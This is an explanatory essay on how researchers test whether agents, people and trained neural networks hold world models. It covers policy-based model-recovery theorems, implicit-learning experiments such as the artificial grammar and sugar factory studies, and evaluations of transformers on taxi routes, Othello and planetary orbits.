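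The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded walker that moves at random will eventually make ten attempts to move right from square 2, so it can achieve the test goals without knowing where it is. It only has to judge at the start which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the true squares and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an agent in a world where everything looked alike could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

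Nayebi's tests are closer to what an agent with limited sight would need in practice. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and only its average performance counts, so it can fail badly at some tests. If two histories strongly favor opposite bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both will bet badly after at least one. The same thing happens to a network that merges squares 2 and 3. But simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would bet on rain whether the chance was 60% or 90%. To find the exact probability, the tester has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known odds.

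### A model in the policy and a model in use

In all these proofs the policy determines the model, so an outsider with enough access to the agent's choices can compute the model. The proofs don't show that the agent stores the model in one place, consults it or could state it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

A clerk could choose the opening moves for the slippery walker using a card written by someone who knows the floor. The rule on the card is to open with "right" if k is 6 or less and "left" if it is 7 or more. A tester could work out from the clerk's answers that the probability is about 0.7, but that number isn't on the card, and the clerk may not even know that there is a floor. The tester could also use the recovered transition function to calculate how long a walk to square 5 would take. The clerk couldn't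 estimate that from the card, so he arguably doesn't hold the model.

A card covering every test goal needn't be very large. The experimental world had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and 25 attempts give 26 values of k, so the card would need 52,000 one-word answers. Directions for reaching each state would add only a few hundred entries. No card could cover every possible goal, because the number of goals grows too quickly with depth. An agent that handled most of them would almost certainly have to calculate its answers from something more compact, and a stored transition function is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to look for a model inside a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proof.

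Altering an agent would show whether it uses a model or follows a card. If it uses a stored value of 0.7, changing that value to 0.2 should change every choice that depends on it, whereas changing one line of the clerk's card changes only one answer. Researchers can try such alterations on a network if they can access its activations.

Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that robots need explicit representations. He would have to concede, though, that an agent needs accurate information about how the world works to become competent at many long goals, whether that information comes from its own experience or from whoever wrote its card. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and in this sense they seem to be right.

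The procedure can also miss a model that an agent has. A network might predict the world accurately but plan badly. It would then fail at many goals, and its responses would mislead the tester.

### How far real systems meet the assumptions

A board game against an opponent whose style never changes comes close to the required environment, if starting a new game counts as a move. Most real settings are further from it. A household robot that breaks a vase can never return to the state in which the vase was whole. The people it works for change their habits, which changes the transition function. The robot also can't see into closed cupboards, and it has to finish its work in a reasonable time.

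The competence requirement is harder to judge. The agent doesn't need to master every goal, because for each transition the proof uses only one either-or goal for each value of k. But an agent trained for practical work may never have seen a goal that involves counting successes in 25 attempts, and may handle it badly even if it knows the probabilities. Some existing agents accept goals in the proof's formal notation, and Richens and colleagues suggest applying the procedure to them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that receive no label for their task and have to work it out from experience. The tester then has no goal to vary, and any model must lie in the agent's memory.

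The tester also needs to know the agent's failure rate, which compares it with the best possible agent. For an easy goal, the success rate is enough to limit the failure rate, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't have a failure rate above 0.05. But at the goals that locate a probability, even a perfect agent succeeds only a little more than half the time, so a low success rate doesn't imply a high failure rate. Richens and colleagues could calculate the best possible success rate because they had generated the world themselves. For a real system, the tester would usually need the transition function to calculate it, and that is what the procedure is supposed to find.

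## Experiments in which people perform better than they can explain

The tester on the slippery floor could only watch an agent's choices, but an experimenter who studies people can also ask them what they know and compare their answers with what they do. If someone performs a task well but can't say how, their knowledge seems to be held but not published. Psychologists have looked for such cases since at least the 1930s and now usually call the knowledge implicit because the person who has it can't report it. In this usage, the reader for whom the knowledge isn't explicit is the person who has it.

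### Sorting strings from an artificial grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber set out to make a laboratory version of language learning, according to *Implicit learning*, a history by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues. He used an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the start to an exit and writes down the letters gets a grammatical string. One diagram produces strings such as MTTTVT and VXVRXR. The diagram is the same kind of model as the walker's row of squares, with points for states and letters for moves.

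*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment by Reber in which people memorised a series of grammatical strings, then had to accept new strings that fitted the rules and reject those that didn't. They sorted 79% of 44 test strings correctly, when guessing would have got about half right, but they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had worked out the rules unconsciously.

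In 1978 Reber and Allen asked people to justify their judgements as they made them. People gave a reason for only 821 of 2,000 judgements, most often that a pair of letters was or wasn't allowed, especially at the start of a string. So they could say something about what they had learned, but they didn't state the grammar.

### Running the sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, gave people a system to control. In one version, the player manages a simulated sugar factory and chooses how many workers to hire on each turn. The factory follows the rule

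P′ = 2W − P,

where P is the last output and P′ the next one, both in thousands of tons, and W is the workforce in hundreds. All three run from 1 to 12, and a result beyond either end counts as 1 or 12. On about two-thirds of turns, chance moves the output one unit up or down.

If the last output was 5,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, the factory makes 11,000 tons (2 × 8 − 5 = 11), or 10,000 or 12,000 with the random change. If the target is 9,000 tons, the player should have hired 700 workers (14 − 5 = 9). But a player who then keeps those 700 gets 5,000 tons (14 − 9 = 5), and without the random changes the output would alternate between 5,000 and 9,000 forever. Staying at 9,000 takes 900 workers. Most people presumably expect the same workforce to make the same amount of sugar each time, so the rule is hard to guess.

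Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. People who had the system explained to them answered more questions correctly but controlled it no better, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they played. The people who controlled the system best tended to give the worst answers. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people learn in two separate ways, one of which might even interfere with the other.

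Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a simpler explanation for why better players did worse on the questionnaire. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, so its transition function is a table of 144 entries. A good player soon reaches the target and stays near it, seeing the same few entries repeatedly, while a bad player sees more of the table. The questionnaire sampled the whole table by asking what would happen after various combinations of output and workforce, so bad players had already seen more of the answers.

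They tested this on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who each played two blocks of 30 turns with a target of 9,000 tons. An output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a hit. As the explanation predicts, players with more hits had seen fewer different transitions, and those who had seen more answered more questions correctly. They didn't claim that this would hold for everyone, since someone who learns nothing will do badly on both measures and someone who works out the equation will do well on both.

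In experiments like this one, people show modest skill and answer questions poorly. The students hadn't mastered the factory on either measure. They averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and about 9 in the second, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A player who knew the equation could average 25. The students also got about 5 of 12 questions right. The scoring accepted neighbouring outputs as well as the correct one, so blind guessing could have averaged up to 3.

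### What a fair questionnaire has to ask

Shanks and St. John turned objections of this kind into two requirements for concluding that people are unaware of what guides their behaviour. The *information criterion* requires the experimenter to establish that the questions are about the information that actually guides the behaviour. The *sensitivity criterion* requires that the questions be able to bring out all the relevant conscious knowledge. Because this is hard to prove, Shanks and St. John accept a test that is at least as good at detecting conscious knowledge as the performance test is.

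An experiment from the 1950s shows why the first criterion matters. People said whatever words came into their heads, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. They produced more and more plurals but couldn't say what prompted the murmur. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they were knowingly following a different rule from the one the experimenter was asking about. Their rule was to stay with the same kind of thing, so a speaker who heard a murmur after "emeralds" would carry on with "rubies" and keep producing plurals.

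People recognise many things that they can't recall without help, so an interview that asks only an open question may be less sensitive than a performance test that uses the original screen and keys. People may also not mention a hunch, or may think that the experimenter wants to hear only about complete rules.

Reber's result looks different when people are asked about fragments of the strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, trained people on grammatical strings and then asked them to recognise pairs of letters. Only 3 of the 25 pairs that had occurred in training seemed less familiar to them than any new pair. They were also about three times as good at detecting strings that contained an illegal pair as strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order. A simple program that used only pair frequencies did about as well as the people, though unlike them it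 ignored how strings began and ended.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, gave people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. Their answers were enough to account for how they sorted whole strings, whereas their free descriptions captured less. People in these experiments therefore seem to have learned mainly fragments and to be able to show this when asked about them. Someone who knows only letter pairs makes mistakes when the longer history matters, as does a network that merges squares 2, 3 and 4 of the walker's row.

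Knowledge of fragments, such as letter pairs, doesn't explain all of people's performance. Altmann and colleagues had people study letter strings and then judge sequences of tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. Studying the letters improved their judgements by about 5%, though no letter pair could have helped with tones. Shanks and St. John suspected that people had noticed a few simple regularities, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, and could have reported them if asked. They may be right, but the experimenters did not ask participants what they had noticed.

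The sensitive tests are also disputed. A person who picks the right next letter may be acting on a feeling with no known source, in which case the test counts unconscious knowledge as conscious. Shanks and St. John replied that without such tests only free description would be left, and it is hard to see how that could ever be sensitive enough. They admitted to assuming that only conscious knowledge affects the answers, which may well be false. Later work supports the objection. People can sort strings better than chance even when they believe they are guessing, which suggests that they can know a string is grammatical without knowing that they know it. In Dienes and Perner's terms, they lack the highest level of explicitness.

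The sugar factory experiment has the same weakness as the grammar experiment. Players may learn separate responses, such as hiring 700 workers after an output of 5,000 tons. They would then do badly on questions about how the factory works, but might do well if asked how many workers they would hire after each output. A questionnaire about how the factory works therefore can't show whether players are aware of those responses.

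The best evidence for two independent ways of learning failed to replicate. In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent had people interact with a computer "person" whose friendliness depended either on the player's latest remark or on the one before. When the rule changed, players who were also generating random letters or digits adapted better in the second version, which they couldn't describe, while players with no extra task adapted better in the first. Shanks and Green tried to repeat this and found no such difference with or without the extra task. They suggested that the original analysis had included people who had learned very little before the rule changed.

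A weak test of awareness can easily create an apparent gap between how people perform and what they know they have learned. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks (2016) later reviewed 73 studies in which people find a target on a screen faster when the arrangement around it repeats, supposedly without noticing the repetition. Most of the 181 awareness tests in these studies found no reliable sign that people had noticed. But when the three combined the results, they found that people recognised the repeated arrangements slightly more often than expected by chance. The individual studies had often been too small to detect this.

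Shanks and St. John accepted that experiments had satisfactorily shown that people often perform better than they can describe, but they thought this was poor evidence that the original *learning* was unconscious. Even patients with severe amnesia don't settle that question. Paul Reber (2013), in a review of brain research, traces part of the field to H.M., a patient who kept some kinds of learning after losing most of his ability to form new memories of events. But a patient who has forgotten a lesson may have been fully aware of its content at the time.

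### What people who can catch a ball say about their gaze

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, applied both criteria to a skill that people had learned long before the experiment. They asked how people know whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball coming straight at them. Films of people catching suggest that they use the angle of their gaze as they follow the ball.

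Suppose someone throws a ball from the catcher's eye height so that it will come down exactly at the catcher's eye, and leave out air resistance. The flight lasts T seconds and the ball approaches at a horizontal speed v. After t seconds it is still v(T − t) away, and it is ½gt(T − t) above eye level, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of the gaze angle α is the height divided by the distance, so

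tan α = gt/(2v).

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows at a constant rate for the whole flight, even after the ball starts to fall, and α keeps rising but more and more slowly. For a throw at 45 degrees, α is about 27 degrees at the ball's highest point and 45 degrees at the catch. If the ball will land in front of the catcher, α will start to fall, and if it will go overhead, α will rise faster and faster. A catcher who runs so that α keeps rising at a decreasing rate will meet the ball.

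In the first experiment, 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games explained how they would know where to move to catch a ball. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student was working the problem out on the spot and still misunderstood how the angle is used. Some credited experience. Others said they looked at where the ball reached its highest point, although nothing special happens to the angle there for someone watching the ball approach.

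In the second experiment, the experimenters gave 24 students the missing clue by explaining what angle of gaze means, then asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. Accuracy was as high as 98% on some paths, but only 28% for the ball caught in front of the eyes. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down for this ball, and they were as confident in this answer as in the others. Practised players did no better than people who rarely touched a ball.

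In the third experiment, nine people tried to catch balls while attending to their gaze, and after each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. They were right 53% of the time when they caught the ball in front of the face, compared with 44% when they had only imagined such catches. Film of the throws showed that the angle of gaze rose throughout each person's catch closest to eye level, but only one of the nine chose "up at a decreasing rate". Six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two said that their gaze had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

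These results meet the sensitivity criterion better than Reber's did. The experimenters named the relevant quantity, offered the right answer among others and asked straight after the catch. Accuracy did improve as the questions became more helpful, as Shanks and St. John would expect. But people who confidently give a wrong answer aren't withholding a correct hunch. The third experiment had only nine participants, though, and six of them were close to the right answer, because a rise that keeps slowing down looks much like one that stops. Stronger evidence comes from the two who reported a drop and the many in the second experiment who imagined one.

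The information criterion is harder to meet, because catchers might be using some other quantity that varies with the angle. Reed and colleagues note that theirs was the only available theory for balls coming straight at the catcher, and that it fitted the movements closely. They also argue that any other quantity would have to be so closely related to the angle that people aware of that quantity could easily work out what their gaze was doing. That is plausible, but people who know one quantity cannot always derive another from it.

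The catchers may not be using a world model at all. The gaze rule doesn't predict where the ball will land. It only determines whether the runner speeds up or slows down, so a catcher who follows it resembles one of Brooks's robots more than Craik's organism with its small-scale model. People can misdescribe a reflex-like skill just as they can misdescribe a model.

### Wrong drawings and well-placed buckets

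Around 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked nearly fifty students to draw the path of a ball after it was shot out of a coiled tube lying flat. The path is straight, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it leaves the tube. About half of the students drew it still curving, including some who had taken physics courses. McCloskey argued that people believe a moving object carries a kind of internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving as it was before.

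The same students had presumably watched balls roll and fly all their lives, but they may still expect real balls to curve. Some people do seem to act on this belief. When McCloskey and Deborah Kohl later asked people to push a puck through a curved section marked on a table, some first swung it in an arc, as if it would keep turning by itself. A wrong belief can therefore guide action, so people don't always know better than they say.

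Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested the same people in three ways on how a ball swinging on a cord moves after the cord is cut. In one task, people watched the swing on a screen and moved a bucket to catch the ball. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. Each task had 48 different trials, repeated five times. After a practice trial, the screen hid the ball's flight and showed only whether it had landed in the bucket, and there was no evidence that people learned from this feedback. In the third task, they drew the path the ball would take on four paper diagrams.

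The experimenters then compared each person's choices on the screen with several models for predicting the ball's path. One used Newton's laws, with some uncertainty about the pendulum's distance and some random error. The others used mistakes people make in drawings, such as having the ball drop straight down or continue along the arc before falling. The Newtonian model gave the best fit for 24 of the 32 people whose results they analysed. Only 7 of the 32 drew roughly Newtonian paths, including 5 of those 24.

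None of the eight others drew the kind of path that best described their own choices on the screen, so their errors don't seem to come from a single false theory that each person applies everywhere. Errors also varied much less from person to person with the bucket than in the drawings. Smith and colleagues conclude that people use different knowledge for different tasks, but they also mention that drawing may just be a much noisier way of getting at the same knowledge. That is hard to rule out with only four drawings per person.

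These experiments come closer than a questionnaire to asking for the same information twice, since the experimenters extended each drawn path to see where it would have put the bucket. But people saw a moving pendulum in two tasks and a still one in the third. In a second experiment, 67 students drew the path on a computer after seeing the pendulum either swing or hang still. Seeing it swing changed their drawings only by changing how fast they thought the ball was going, and didn't lead them to apply better physics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that mistakes like those McCloskey found largely disappear when people see and judge realistic moving scenes. If Smith and colleagues are right, showing motion isn't enough to remove these mistakes, because the form of the answer also matters.

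McCloskey's finding still holds for what people draw, but it is weaker evidence about the knowledge they use when they handle things. The bucket results show that most people's predictions are close to Newton's for one pendulum of a familiar kind, but not that anyone has Newton's equations in their head.

### False reasons for a choice

People also misreport why they made a choice. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a survey in a shop, where 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but said they had chosen based on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

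In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later named a brand of detergent. Learning "ocean" with "moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Most said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations usually don't observe what caused their choice, and instead give a cause that seems reasonable. In support, they reported that people who had only heard about an experiment tended to give the same reasons as those who had taken part. The ball catchers seem to have done something similar when they imagined the throw from the side.

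The stockings experiment does poorly on the information criterion. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that people probably looked at the pairs from left to right and compared each with the best so far. If they tended to prefer the later of two equal pairs, position affected the choice only through the order of inspection, and the immediate cause of the choice was an impression of quality. Someone who answered "this pair seemed better" would have reported that impression correctly, even though the stockings were identical.

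The detergent result has a different weakness. When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them, so some were willing to report an influence they hadn't mentioned in answer to the open question. Their agreement may have been another reasonable guess, since the direct question suggested the cause. Even so, a sincere and sensible reason can be wrong or leave out an influence, and a listener can't tell this from the answer alone. The same problem arises when a language model gives reasons for its output.

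### What a gap leaves open

Suppose that two people keep the sugar factory's output near 9,000 tons equally well, and neither can explain how. The first remembers only which workforce to choose after each output. The second has learned how output depends on the workforce and the previous output. If the target changes to 5,000 tons after an output of 7,000, the second can choose 600 workers at once, because 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, while the first has to start learning again. Changing the target can therefore reveal a difference in what they know that an interview could not.

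Even then, the second player could have memorised all 144 transitions, be using an unspoken version of the equation, or be relying on the strengths of many connections between nerve cells, none of which stands for a worker or a ton of sugar. If all three give the same predictions, the player will choose the same workforces, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how long the choices take, which mistakes the player makes, or recordings from the brain.

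McLeod and Maass simulated ball catching with small neural networks that received the changing gaze angle and produced an acceleration forwards or backwards. They kept the networks that got closest to the ball, mixed their structures at random to make new ones, and repeated this about fifty times. The resulting network ran so that its gaze angle rose at a decreasing rate, as people do, although nobody had programmed that rule into it. Reed and colleagues think that people also store the rule in the connections of a neural network, and that people can't report it because it isn't made of concepts. That may be true, but their nine catchers would have given the same wrong answers if the rule had been stored as a sentence they couldn't read.

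## Behavioural tests of trained networks

Researchers can test a neural network far more thoroughly than they can test a person. A network doesn't tire, and it doesn't learn from the questions as long as its weights stay fixed, so researchers can run it on thousands of histories and compare its predictions with a published model. They can also copy it and train each copy on a different new task. With both methods, researchers have found networks that perform their original task almost perfectly but fail at closely related ones.

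### When two histories share a state

A network that treats the walker's squares 2, 3 and 4 as the same still gets every next move right, so only longer continuations can reveal the mistake. For example, three moves to the right are legal from square 2 but not from square 3.

In the late 1950s the logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem based on this kind of comparison. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. If this sorts the legal histories into a finite number of groups, a machine with one state per group can keep track of what is legal, and no machine with fewer states can. The walker's infinitely many possible histories fall into only five groups. "Right" and "right, right, left" belong to the same group because both end on square 2. The definition depends only on which continuations are legal, so a tester can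 apply it to a network without knowing how the network stores anything.

In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether the next move a network rated most likely was legal. The paper illustrates the weakness of that check with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that always gives all seven columns equal probability is right in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. A network can therefore be right nearly always and still have learned almost nothing about the state, although one that listed the legal next moves correctly after every possible history would also be right about all longer sequences.

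They proposed two measures. *Compression* uses pairs of histories that end in the same state, such as "stay, right" and "right, right, left". The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. *Distinction* uses pairs that end in different states. It compares the continuations that are valid after only one of the two histories with those that the network accepts after only one. Recall is the share of the first set that is also in the second, and precision is the share of the second set that is also in the first. A network gives almost every move some small probability, so the researchers counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%.

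### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example listed a starting point and a destination from real taxi rides, then a route as a series of compass directions. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, which can draw on all the earlier items in a sequence when predicting the next. They never received the map. One learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and one from random wandering.

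All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The networks did much worse on the new measures. The last two columns of the table give the share of routes that were valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might require.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
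|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest in traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about two-thirds of such routes will have none, and the first network completed 69%. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail, whereas the woman who knows her old town can find another way when a street is closed.

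Vafa and colleagues also used a program to draw a map from the network's routes. The program kept the true intersections and used a true street wherever one fitted the directions. It added a false street only when no true one fitted, and chose the one that let the route continue for longest. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had flyovers across other streets, and streets that left one intersection in one direction and reached the next from an impossible one. When the researchers inserted random errors into valid routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network's errors therefore weren't just random mistakes in reporting a correct map. But the program has to turn any set of routes into a single map, so the strange map doesn't show that the network contains one like it, and the network may have no map at all.

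Some of the low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The researchers generated the test histories from random walks through the street map, and the training data of a network trained only on shortest routes would not have included such paths. A good model of the streets should still handle them, though.

That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes, but its compression score of 0.50 understates how much it learned. A pair of histories failed if the network accepted even one of 30 sampled continuations, each a whole route, after one history but not after the other. The score also depends on the threshold, and lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised compression to 0.79 while distinction recall stayed at 0.97. The network seems to have learned much of the street plan, as its success with detours also suggests, but its predictions still seem to depend on the route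 already taken, when only the present position and destination should matter. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the compression score was 100%, so that test alone would have missed this dependence.

The training data made a similar difference in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. Kenneth Li's group had earlier trained one network on championship games and another on random legal games. Both predicted legal moves well. On compression, the championship network scored 0.00 and the random-game network 0.98. With a 10% chance of a detour at each move, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, while the random-game network completed 97%. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence of what happens after a bad one.

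Large language models of the time did poorly on a small logic puzzle about three people and three seats. GPT-4 always found the right answer when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other (compression score 0.21). The models had to reason to reach each answer, so some of these failures may have been reasoning mistakes rather than signs that the two sets of clues produced different internal states.

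### A network that predicts orbits

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a network learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of up to ten planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position.

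The network predicted the planets' positions extremely well, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that its predictions account for) above 0.9999. This figure alone overstates the network's skill, because planets move little between observations and repeating the last position also gives a small error. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's.

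Kepler could also have predicted these orbits, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws, the researchers *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on a new task. The test relies on *inductive bias*, the way a learner tends to extrapolate when several answers fit the data. A physicist who sees a few values of an unknown quantity will try formulas that use mass, distance and velocity. A network with a Newtonian world model should also extrapolate using those quantities.

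They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of the Newtonian state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones. They compared the copies with an oracle, a simple learner that received the true state directly.

Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even with 1% of the true forces as examples. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and collected its predictions for new ones. They used symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, to look for the law behind those predictions in five random samples. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

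| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

These formulas make no physical sense, and three of them don't include distance. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

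Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. The five formulas don't quite show that, because the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas could be five poor fits to one complicated function that has no short formula. That would still be evidence that the network isn't using Newton's law, which does have a short formula.

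A more serious worry is that the network may have lacked information about mass. A planet's mass cancels out of its orbit, as the derivation of Mars's year showed, so a network given only positions can hardly work out a small planet's mass, whereas the oracle was given the masses. The researchers did give the network two known forces from each test system during fine-tuning, which would be enough to determine the product of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and their motion reveals the masses. The formula for that network was m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong. So missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though they may have made the first task much harder than the oracle's result suggests.

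### Scores for the walker and for Othello

With a finite number of states the researchers could measure inductive bias more directly, and one of their examples was the walker itself. They trained networks on random legal walks and then gave each square a label of 0 or 1 at random. Squares 1, 3 and 4 might get 1, for instance, and squares 2 and 5 get 0. A copy of the network learned from 100 labelled histories and then labelled new ones. If it extrapolated by square, it would give 1 to every new history that ended on square 3. The researchers did this 100 times, drawing new histories and labels at random each time, and calculated two scores:

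- *Respecting state* measures how often a fine-tuned copy gives the same label to two histories that end in the same state.
- *Distinguishing state* measures how often it gives different labels to two histories that end in different states.

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A high score on one means little unless the other is also high, because a copy that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but distinguish no states, while a copy that labelled at random would distinguish states well but respect state badly.

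| Network | Walker, respecting | Walker, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| LSTM without earlier training | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. That suits the walker task, which only requires keeping a running count of rights minus lefts. Three other designs that update a memory as they read scored between the LSTM and the transformer. All the networks did better on shorter rows.

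Every network's top-ranked next move for the walker was legal 100% of the time. But "stay" is legal on every square, so a network could get that score by always predicting "stay".

The Othello results are stranger, because a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly scored no better at respecting state than one that started from random weights. It scored worse at distinguishing states. If these scores measured everything the network had learned about the board, it would have learned nothing useful.

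Another experiment in the same paper shows that it had. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on ordinary questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. The transformer with earlier training answered that question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without. The two experiments may have given different results partly because boards that differ by one disc usually have similar disc counts but unrelated random labels. A network that represents the board disc by disc will tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers its score for distinguishing states even if it has every disc right. That doesn't explain why the transformer often gave the same board different labels, which suggests that its answers also depended on the order of the moves.

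Networks that scored better on the two measures also tended to be more accurate on three such questions, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. With only five types of network, the two lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate by state, they may use a coarser grouping. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by their legal next moves, because training rewards those moves. For the walker, this would put squares 2, 3 and 4 in one group and squares 1 and 5 each in their own. In Othello, many different boards allow the same moves.

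To check this, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states in two. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. On the walker, the figures were 0.626 and 0.710. In both games, all five types of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole Othello board from a list of moves. The reproduced board often contained errors, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board.

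So the networks tend to confuse states that allow the same next moves, but they don't merge them completely, or the score for those pairs would be close to zero. The walker's result could also arise because the network's count of position is slightly imprecise, which would make it confuse nearby squares most often. Squares 2, 3 and 4, which allow the same moves, are close together, while pairs with different legal moves include distant ones such as 1 and 5.

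A network that held only the legal next moves couldn't keep predicting legal moves throughout a game, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones two turns later. A network whose predictions are so often right must therefore hold more information about the board, whether or not it uses that information when it learns a new task.

### Language models and the force on a planet

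Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a network trained only on positions, these models were trained on many physics textbooks and can state Newton's law in words. The researchers couldn't fine-tune them, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the strength at the rest. The researchers explained in the prompt what the positions were but called the forces only "outcomes".

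Most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbit network's but no more physically correct. The task is easy for anyone who recognises what the numbers represent. In the paper's example, the planet's distance from the sun falls from 27.0 to 25.6 units. The masses don't change, so the force must be multiplied by (27.0/25.6)², a rise of about 11%, and one known force is enough to calculate all the others.

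The models resemble a student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration but doesn't use it to make predictions, except that the student knows the question is about force. A second prompt that named the quantity would make the comparison fairer, because a failure then couldn't come from not recognising it. The test was also small and required 450 numbers in a single answer, and the models date from the first half of 2025. It shows that being able to state a law didn't ensure that these models would apply it unprompted, but it doesn't show that they couldn't apply it.

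### Learning a new task and holding a model

The strongest objection to the orbit and Othello results is that fine-tuning measures how a network learns, when the question was what it already holds. Suppose a taxi driver who knows every street is shown a few that the council will resurface next year and has to guess the rest. He might go by the streets' names and ignore their locations. Bad guesses would show only that he didn't use his mental map for this task, not that he lacked one.

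Vafa and colleagues say they are studying a learning algorithm rather than a fixed network, because people use such networks mainly as a starting point for new tasks. Their result is the relevant one for someone who wants to adapt an orbit network to other problems in physics, but it is weaker evidence about the network before anyone adapted it.

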